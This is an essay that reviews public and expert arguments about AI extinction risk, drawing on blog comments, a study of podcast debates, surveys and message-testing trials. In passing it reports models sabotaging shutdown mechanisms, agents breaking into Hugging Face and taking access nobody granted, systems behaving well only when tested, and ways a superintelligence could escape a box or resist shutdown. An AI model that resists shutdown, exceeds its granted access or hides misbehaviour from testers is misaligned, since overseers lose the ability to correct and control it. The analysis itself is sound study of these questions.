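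Least privilege makes an assistant less useful, and people tend to widen its permissions when it keeps stopping to ask. It does nothing about text that a model has already learned from, or about what the model can infer from public posts. A capable agent may also find access that nobody gave it, as the agents at Hugging Face did, so engineers have to enforce the limits as well as state them. Least privilege also offers little protection against the owner of a system, because the owner decides what counts as the job. A police force that defines the job as watching everyone can give its software access to everything and still claim to be following the rule.

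## How people argue about AI catastrophe online

The advice to limit what a program can do also comes up in online arguments about AI, sometimes as a reason not to worry about anything else. Alexander's *Practically-a-book review* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers a debate about whether developers could avoid disaster by building AI tools instead of agents. In the comments, one reader dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and worried instead about "giving any computer program, intelligent or not, control over something inherently dangerous". The reader argued that even an Atari, a 1980s home computer, would be terribly dangerous with nuclear launch codes, though it would have no ill intent.

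Another reader in the same discussion made the instrumental argument that training will favour systems that preserve themselves. Staying switched on is no use in a game of Go, the reader argued, but it helps with a wide range of goals in the real world. The reader imagined an AI that collects paperclips, which would collect none if it let someone turn it off but might collect 10³³ if it didn't.

The argument about the Atari has these steps:

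1. A program can do harm without meaning to.
2. How much harm it can do depends on what people let it control.
3. So the danger comes from handing over control, however intelligent the program is.

The argument about paperclips has these:

1. Some systems will plan ahead in pursuit of goals in the real world.
2. Staying on helps with most of those goals.
3. Training favours whatever helps a system do well at its goal.
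4. So such systems will tend to resist shutdown.

The two lists are compatible. The Atari could kill millions of people, but it has no motive to, and anyone nearby can unplug it. The paperclip collector has a motive to stay plugged in but may have no means of doing so. The worst case combines the two, with a planning system in charge of something dangerous. Under the paperclip argument, limiting what an AI controls could also be hard, because a capable agent may find access that nobody gave it, whereas an Atari controls only what people connect to it.

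The paperclip calculation leaves out the chance that resistance fails. This omission hardly matters for a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, because a one in a billion chance of getting 10³³ paperclips is still worth 10²⁴ on average. But a system that wants only a hundred paperclips and already has them gains nothing by resisting. Another reader said that formal proofs supported the general idea, though only for some kinds of agent. Thorstad doubts that such theorems show much about catastrophe.

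So the two readers disagree only about whether the danger from autonomous AI deserves separate attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a fuller case for the view that it doesn't. (Most of them are academic philosophers, but Uuk works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.) On this view, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, malice or believing hype about AI. We already have good reasons to deal with those failings, so we don't need to devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over.

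Swoboda and colleagues reply that some dangers might arise without anyone failing. Several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous together. A defender could call that a failure of coordination, but if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. To find out which failings matter most, someone has to study the scenarios. For example, an official deciding whether to let a system control weapons would want to know whether it might resist being disconnected.

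### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied arguments about AI on a much larger scale, using Lex Fridman's podcast interviews with scientists, executives and other guests, which typically last two or three hours. The September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, except for two that were unavailable.

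Language models did most of the reading. Two of them, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and supporting premises. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their work at each stage and made the final decision. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances.

The models sorted the premises into five types.

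| Type | What the premise is about | Example from a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Formal checks of software never reach 100% certainty (Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually (Yann LeCun, AI researcher) |
| Causal | What leads to what | If some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them (LeCun) |
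| Definitional | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science (Marc Andreessen, investor) |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable to AI company (Andrew Huberman, neuroscientist) |

The models also filled in premises that a guest seemed to rely on but never stated, and 76% of conclusions needed at least one such premise. Guests stated over 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated.

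Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 were about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs, and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. They classified 82% of the pairs as inconsistent, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships. People who sounded opposed about jobs or relationships were therefore often talking about different things.

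For each pair that did conflict, the models searched for contradictory premises. They separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the two people settled a root. For example, LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks, and that engineers will make AI safe through decades of refinement, as they did with jet engines. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

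The seven contradictions identified by the models stem from three disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Both consider human extinction unacceptable.

Koçak and colleagues then compared the roots with what they would expect if contradictions were equally likely in every type of premise. LeCun and Yampolskiy used 23 premises between them, 12 of them factual, so we would expect about 52% of their roots to be factual, but only one of the three was. The table gives the average share of each type of root, with the expected share in brackets.

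| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk. Factual disputes were only half as common as expected. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about relationships, where guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine connection, but that debate was small enough that chance could explain the difference from the expected shares.

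If the result is right, optimists and pessimists about extinction mostly want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Evidence can settle a causal question in a way that it can't settle a clash of values. An economist who is wrong about AI and jobs can find out from next year's employment figures, but the clearest test of whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one, and that evidence may arrive too late.

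Even the 19% probably overstates how often the guests disagree about the present. One of the three roots of disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy counts as factual, but it concerns whether the past is a guide to a new kind of danger. The method could also miss some factual disagreement, because it records a contradiction only when both people address the same claim. A guest who talks only about AI's mistakes and one who talks only about its successes may never contradict each other, though their choice of facts could explain much of their disagreement.

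### How far to trust the coding

To check the models' work, two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then read the 200 arguments the models had extracted from the same summaries. Both students accepted 196 of them without reservation and found nothing invented. An earlier version of the method did worse. At least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of its 109 arguments.

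That check can't reveal anything the summaries left out or distorted, because language models wrote them too. It also doesn't cover the later steps, which produced the main result. For these steps, Koçak and colleagues report only how often the models agreed with each other. On existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude found 74% of the contradictions, and they gave the same type to 85% of the ones they both found. This is reasonable agreement, but models trained on similar text could also make the same mistakes.

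The thousands of pairs also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. When Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, causal roots were still 6 to 17 percentage points more common than expected, and forecasts were 11 to 19 points more common. The broad pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of which conclusions were sampled.

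A more serious limit is that Fridman chose the guests, and most are experts or work close to the field. The study shows how prominent people argue in front of a large audience, but their listeners might reason quite differently.

### Designed by people, or emerging from training

The models also grouped the causal arguments on each side into mechanisms, which Koçak and colleagues arranged by hand under a few questions. They summarise the debate about existential risk as a contrast between *design* and *emergence*. Optimists tend to treat AI as something its makers design and can therefore anticipate and control, while pessimists tend to treat it as a process in which unforeseen abilities and failures emerge.

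The most common reason for pessimism, given in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, is that a very capable system would pursue a goal that doesn't take people into account, and would seek resources and its own survival along the way. This is close to the technical argument. The second most common, given in 11 arguments, is that technology develops faster than people's ability to manage it. The most common reason for optimism, given in 10 arguments, is that there is no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Another, given in six arguments, is that AI lacks dangerous drives because it did not evolve.

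Developers design the training of current language models, but the models' behaviour emerges from that training, so neither side of the contrast is quite right. Developers are in some ways more like dog breeders than bridge builders. A breeder can make a gentle dog very likely by choosing the parents carefully, but can't specify its temperament directly or be sure how it will react to its first firework. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both accept this description and still disagree about how close training can come to engineering.

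The mechanisms don't divide neatly into expert and lay ones either. Four speakers described an uprising by hostile machines like the ones in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*. Eight speakers argued that the danger comes from people rather than autonomous AI. The study counts this as optimism about existential risk, so an "optimist" may still be very worried about what people will do with AI. Seven others were counted as pessimistic for arguing that a few governments or companies could use powerful AI to gain permanent control over everyone else.

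### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities' older study *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines how ordinary people argue against catastrophic risk. Researchers showed Americans the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. 31.2% disagreed with it, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed with the statement and 26% had disagreed.

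| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change, war or pandemics matter more |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't wipe out humanity |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI isn't a threat now, though it might become one |
| Control | 8.8% | People will always program or regulate AI |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do a lot of good |
| Not capable | 5.0% | AI isn't intelligent, conscious or independent enough |
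| Sci-fi | 2.9% | The fear comes from films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

An answer could count under several themes. The 0.6% was two people, so roughly 330 people disagreed in all. About 29 of them, less than 3% of everyone in the survey, mentioned control. The belief that people will always control AI, which alignment researchers often try to refute, was therefore a rare reason for rejecting the statement.

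Priorities were probably the most common theme because the statement named pandemics and nuclear war, which prompted people to compare them with AI. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". People who disagreed for this reason could still support action on AI. The theme was more common among younger people who disagreed (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%), and climate change came up especially often.

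Many people in the "not extinction" group gave no reason, but some were worried about other harms. One thought governments using AI on their own people were a much greater danger than a rogue system. The mentions of benefits are harder to interpret, because a technology can be both useful and dangerous. Some people who mentioned benefits compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted controls, while others just disliked the pessimism.

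The survey is now mainly of historical interest. One respondent couldn't believe disaster was close when Siri, Apple's voice assistant, kept getting dictated messages wrong. Someone with the same doubts today would probably need a different example.

The evidence is too thin to show how common each argument is online. Neither this survey nor the podcast study measures what people write on Reddit, YouTube or X, and a few comments under one blog post are too small a sample to make up for that. Survey respondents wrote for a researcher, whereas people on social media may choose arguments that will get a reaction, and the platform then affects which ones others see. Still, five objections recur across these sources often enough to be worth examining.

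### "Other problems come first"

A government has limited money and attention, climate change is already doing damage, and dangerous AI may never exist. Someone could accept that AI might cause extinction and still think the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere.

Whether they are right depends partly on numbers that people rarely state. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in a million means 8,000. The answer also depends on how much the money would reduce the risk. Two people with the same values could reach opposite priorities because one thinks extinction is ten thousand times likelier than the other does. Their disagreement would be about a forecast, and Koçak and colleagues found that kind of disagreement more than twice as often as expected in the debate about extinction.

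Critics in the media often claim that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda and colleagues list four supposed effects of this talk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives who want to regulate themselves, companies talking about the future instead of the present, and politicians writing laws for systems that don't exist. The critics say that misinformation, privacy violations and biased algorithms get less attention than they should as a result.

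They find little evidence for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives in other industries already had plenty of influence over policy, and they usually played down the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, which is nearly the opposite of what the critics would predict.

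These examples don't prove that talk of extinction displaced nothing, since we can't see which laws legislators would have written without it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data could reduce discrimination now but do little to prevent a takeover. But even if the objection is entirely right about distraction, it doesn't show that the danger is small, because a warning can distract people whether or not it is true.

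### "AI is not capable yet"

On the podcast, guests who thought superintelligence was far off argued that progress has been narrow and gradual, and that general intelligence may require breakthroughs beyond current methods. One guest doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself, because speeding up one part of a complicated system usually creates a bottleneck elsewhere. Scientists, for example, keep improving their tools, yet they use exponentially more resources to make discoveries at a steady rate. Others argued that society should have time to notice and respond, because AI needs huge data centres that take years to build.

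This is a serious argument against a sudden takeover. However, many respondents in the Rethink Priorities survey concluded that AI needn't be a priority now solely because it couldn't yet cause extinction. That conclusion also depends on AI not becoming capable of it soon, on people noticing when it does, and on their then having enough time to fix the problem. If dangerous systems were 15 years away and making them safe took 20 years of research, that research would have had to start five years ago to finish in time.

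Dangerous AI abilities may appear with little warning. Swoboda and colleagues point out that models have developed abilities their makers didn't predict, and that scientific progress sometimes comes in jumps. If so, the lack of alarming abilities today is only weak evidence that none will appear in the next few years.

The objection is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, when one respondent wrote that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. That description doesn't fit newer agents that can break into another company's computers. But permanently taking control from humanity is much harder than breaking into a company, and new abilities don't prove that the rest will follow.

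Another respondent remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to think AI will never destroy humanity, since people predicted flying machines for centuries before anyone built one that worked.

### "We can switch it off"

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and would turn the computers off. By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it. Swoboda and colleagues develop his 2016 point into an argument that people could intervene at any of several checkpoints. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access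 to terrible weapons and fail to shut it down.

The argument is somewhat stronger because AI depends on people. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need us for electricity, chips and repairs, and so would want to preserve us, much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. That would change only if machines could run the whole economy, which would take years and give people many chances to reconsider.

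Many checkpoints are reassuring if they fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each stops a dangerous system 80% of the time. All five would fail only about three times in 10,000. But if there is also a one in ten chance that nobody recognises the system as dangerous, perhaps because it behaves well until it is ready to act, then all the checkpoints could fail together for the same reason. That would raise the overall chance of failure to about 10%, roughly 300 times higher.

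Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are unlikely to work, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, manipulate people, hide copies of itself and become so entangled with power grids that switching it off would cause chaos. This seems right for a superintelligence as they define it, which greatly outperforms people in almost every area, including persuasion and planning. Nearly any safeguard would fail against such a system. Their argument is much weaker for the less capable systems that would presumably come first. In experiments, some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but a clearer instruction was enough to stop at least one of them, and Hugging Face managed to lock out OpenAI's agents.

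Some commenters on Alexander's post preferred to keep a dangerous AI in a sealed box from the start. One suggested welding the box shut and posting disciplined guards with orders to shoot anyone who tried to let the AI out. Others replied that people build such an AI to cure cancer, get rich or gain a military advantage, and get nothing from it unless they act on what it tells them. Once they follow a complicated recipe they don't fully understand, the AI is affecting the world even though it never left the box. Another commenter asked how sure we could be that everyone else who built one would choose equally suspicious guards.

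Steven Pinker prefers to intervene earlier. If a doomsday computer is possible, he says, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues also find this the most promising option, but it requires people to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. They point out that no leading developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The heads of two leading companies have since called for slower development, so agreement may be more achievable than it seemed. But one of Alexander's readers had already raised the harder case of a North Korean AI, whose builders might have no interest in an agreement.

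### "It only does what it is programmed to do"

A respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey wrote that AI "will only do as programed". This is partly right, because everything a model does results from its training, its instructions and the software around it. Some podcast guests said that rules should be easier to enforce on machines than on people, who get tired, take bribes and change their minds.

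"As programmed" can mean either that a model's behaviour results from what its programmers did or that they intended it. The first can be true without the second, as bugs in ordinary software show. A language model's behaviour can differ even more from what its programmers intended, because an algorithm sets its billions of weights and no programmer writes a rule for each situation.

One of Alexander's readers explained the difference with a chess program. We have told the program only to make its score as high as possible, though we may think we have told it to do so by winning games. The score is connected to chess only because we raise it when the program makes good moves. If the program could change the score directly, it would be doing exactly what we told it to do, and it would have no reason to play chess.

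Another respondent argued that AI companies "clearly can control exactly what it does", because they already filter out illegal and sexual content. Filters are good evidence that developers can influence a model's behaviour, but not that they control it exactly, and people regularly find ways around them. Getting a chatbot to refuse a request is also easier than ensuring that an agent working on a task for weeks never does anything its developers would object to.

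LeCun has a better version of the objection, about systems that people could build. He argues that an AI designed around explicit objectives could have rules such as "obey humans" built in. He says language models can't be controlled this way, so by his own account the objection fails for the systems most people use today. For the systems he proposes, it depends on whether engineers can define "obey" well enough. A system might follow an order literally but ignore what the person obviously meant, or have to choose between two people who want different things.

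### "It has no drives, because it did not evolve"

Pinker objects to the idea that AI would seek to dominate, arguing that despots exist because of natural selection. LeCun adds that nobody has much incentive to build a desire to dominate into AI, while companies have a strong incentive to build obedient products. But an agent with the job of reducing delays at a port could resist being replaced without any desire to dominate, because its replacement would allow more delays.

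People who accept that AI has no evolved instincts can still be either optimistic or pessimistic about it. Most guests who made the point to Fridman found it reassuring, but Koçak and colleagues classify one argument based on it as pessimistic. According to that argument, evolved minds are a tiny part of all possible minds, so self-preservation isn't inevitable in AI. Whether a system has it depends on how people design the system, and they might design it badly.

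Yudkowsky and others compare AI training to evolution as a warning. Natural selection shaped us to leave as many descendants as possible, yet most people who learn this don't decide to have as many children as they can. An AI might likewise understand what its developers intended without sharing that goal. The comparison is imperfect because evolution has no foresight or intent, while developers can test a model and retrain it to correct mistakes.

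AI also undergoes a kind of selection, as developers keep the versions that score well and customers choose the ones they like. Selection can favour gentleness, as it did when people turned wolves into dogs, though one podcast guest thought that competition would favour aggressive, self-copying systems that would eventually displace us. The outcome depends largely on what people can observe when they choose. A breeder lives with a dog for years and would usually notice if it was dangerous, but a developer who selects for good behaviour in tests could end up with a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

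## Whether hearing the technical argument changes people's minds

Readers of Alexander's blog debated AI catastrophe in the comments, but their comments don't show whether anyone changed their mind. To find out, researchers have to question the same people before and after they encounter the argument, or compare people who encountered it with similar people who didn't. Several researchers have tried this with a public talk, news headlines, campaign messages and readings for AI experts.

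Hearing the argument could make a person more worried, better able to explain why a machine might resist shutdown, or more willing to support a law on AI. Any of these can happen without the others. A listener might leave a frightening talk more worried but with the mistaken idea that the argument depends on AI hating us. Another might understand the argument, find a weak step in it and worry less.

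### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years. He summarised the book's argument for about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35, and took questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments. One, similar to Katja Grace's, was that language models may be better able than other kinds of AI to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing.

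*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that 89 of about 180 audience members completed both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

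| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Most people (61%) gave the same answer twice. They chose from seven ranges, so the survey could miss small changes. Among those who had heard only a little, nine changed their answers, which rose by about 20 points on average, equal to one step in the middle of the scale.

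All nine raised their estimates. If increases and decreases were equally likely, that would happen about once in 512 times, so luck is a poor explanation. But the argument may not have caused the increases. The nine had just listened to Soares for an hour and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if unimpressed listeners were more likely to leave early, the average change is too high. A control group that heard an equally gloomy talk on another subject would have shown how much estimates rise after an hour of thinking about any disaster.

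Another problem with the pattern by familiarity is that Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who found much of the talk surprising might say they had previously heard "a little", while someone with the same background who learned nothing new might say "a moderate amount". That could produce part of the difference between the groups. The experts' downward shift comes from two people.

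The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. That left little room for agreement to rise. It reached 96%, though strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The estimates were high partly because the survey told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so someone who answered 70% might still expect governments to step in.

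People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard little about the topic before. Those who changed their estimates tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. They are probably right, but a good speaker can also make people more confident of something false.

They did not question anyone again weeks later, so the change may have faded. King's College London's *study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment on AI in government that provides some evidence that new information about AI can have a lasting effect. Participants worked under an algorithmic boss, and whether that went well or badly did not change their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did change their views, and the change was still there days later.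 Sceptics became more supportive after reading about benefits such as greater consistency. Estimates of the chance of extinction may be less stable than views on these familiar public services.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The best controlled experiments on warnings of catastrophe used news headlines. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection that such warnings distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

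The researchers randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

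Headlines about existential risk from AI raised ratings of its capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested, three or four of which would be expected to pass the usual threshold by chance alone. A minute or two of reading made people somewhat more worried, though they still considered immediate harms more likely.

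Only the second experiment gave any real hint that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

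That is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't push present harms out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about governments and funders, whose time and money are more obviously limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Swoboda and colleagues accept that warnings could distract people if they were very abstract, concerned only systems that don't exist and explicitly played down current harms.

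The experiments are weaker evidence about the technical argument, because a headline gives the conclusion without the steps. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that the conclusion meant little to some readers. Someone who took extinction literally would presumably rate it as worse than biased hiring software. Participants may have been thinking of something milder, or may have rated both so highly that the scale left no room for a difference.

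### Concrete harms or extinction

Even if warnings of extinction don't distract people, they may not get anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and that campaigners would do better to talk about jobs and children. They work for campaign, policy and communications organisations and want the public to demand stricter rules for AI.

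They give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, and when they can't, they cling to their existing views. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives, such as a teenager confiding in a chatbot, than to an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

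An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find which of 18 short messages, on six themes, would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling from each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

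This method ranks the 18 messages against each other but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly lower a theme's score. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The ranking also doesn't show why extinction did badly. People may have been avoiding thoughts of death, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, or they may have thought extinction unlikely.

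The jobs result is less useful to campaigners than it looks, because people in focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

A British trial had a stronger design because it randomly assigned people to read about different harms. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, reports scores on the lab's index of willingness to act of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index compares each harm with the most effective one, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

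Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, had listed tangible actions like this as an outcome to measure. But the forum post gives only the overall figure, so we can't tell whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

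Extinction came last in both the United States and Britain, and the result is more believable because the methods were different. The results differ on what campaigners should talk about instead. Jobs came first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, though the American test had no environmental messages.

The forum post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest, so a gap of this size isn't surprising. The people who signed may also have been worried about their electricity bills rather than AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* doesn't make this comparison but similarly concludes that protests against future superintelligence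 "can only rally so many people".

Some campaigners say that talking plainly about extinction works. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. He says the people who had advised the group to focus on current issues were wrong.

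The 112 lawmakers show that mentioning extinction needn't put politicians off. ControlAI had no comparison group that heard only about jobs, so we can't tell whether mentioning extinction works better than mentioning jobs. Persuading a politician in a private briefing is also quite different from getting thousands of people to march. Both sides could be right, since a minister can act on a danger that would never draw a large protest.

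### When an example replaces a warning

The break-in at Hugging Face gave campaigners a concrete example of AI acting by itself. At the time, the consultancy Engagious happened to be testing messages about AI risk with groups of conservative and liberal Americans, using dial tests in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script.

In late July the script justified fear of catastrophe by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that these warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August sessions, the consultants replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

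This result fits part of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because the catastrophic message worked better when a real event supported it. They similarly attribute the success of the 1983 nuclear war film *The Day After* to its viewers' knowledge of Hiroshima. But the result is also evidence against dropping the subject of catastrophe altogether.

The evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, in the August version it added an admission that the risk sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. The summary also includes no dial scores, so "sizable" is the consultants' own description of the effect.

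National polls found high levels of concern the following month. In one, nearly three quarters of Americans were worried that AI could threaten human survival. Trippenbach and colleagues had claimed that fear of extinction doesn't lead to action, and a poll about concern doesn't test that claim, even if the break-in caused the concern.

The timing doesn't show what caused the concern either. Between July and late September, Americans could also have heard about the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, the company heads' calls for a slowdown and plans for a data centre near their homes. Pollsters mostly hadn't asked the same questions just before the break-in. Quinnipiac had repeated a question about harm in daily life, and the answers had hardly changed since March.

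Even the earlier trend is unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues described concern about losing control of AI as steady at around 60%, but according to the forum post, a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, found that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. We can't say how far concern rose if we don't know where it stood before the summer.

A pollster could isolate the effect of hearing about the break-in by giving a random half of a sample a short account of it before asking everyone about extinction. That would have been easiest in August, when most people apparently hadn't heard the story.

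### What AI experts know and fear

If people doubt the technical argument mainly because they haven't heard it, the same should be true of AI experts, many of whom work on other problems. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or better, and 63% had never heard of it or recognised only the name. The paper's opening summary misstates this result by saying that 21% "had heard of" the term.

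Experts who knew the term better were less likely to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew this term well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

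Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. It is just as plausible that scepticism causes the unfamiliarity, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it than people who find the idea silly.

Safety researchers could also account for much of the correlation, although they made up only about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most. They knew the safety terms best, and they agreed much less than academics did that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5 compared with 3.27. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People choose to become safety researchers partly because they are worried about the risks, so their answers are weak evidence of how the argument affects someone who isn't.

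A sceptic could use the same data to argue that some experts may be worried because they are less familiar with how models work, just as unfamiliarity with safety research may explain others' lack of concern. The most concerned experts knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning, such as the statistical methods in the survey.

Field ran an experiment that could have distinguished between these explanations. He randomly gave participants one of four readings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI risk, an older essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario about the near future, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment would probably have missed anything but a large effect. About 90% of the experts he emailed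 never replied, and he can't know whether they were more or less worried than those who did.

Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who had heard a lot about the argument gave much the same estimates as those who had heard a little. This is only weak evidence that knowledge has no effect, because people who had studied the argument and dismissed it probably didn't attend.

Larger surveys measure experts' concern without asking whether they know the argument. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely extinction or a similar outcome was in four differently worded questions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% for most versions and 10% for one. A researcher could answer 5% after working through the argument's premises, or because a number close to zero would sound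 arrogant.

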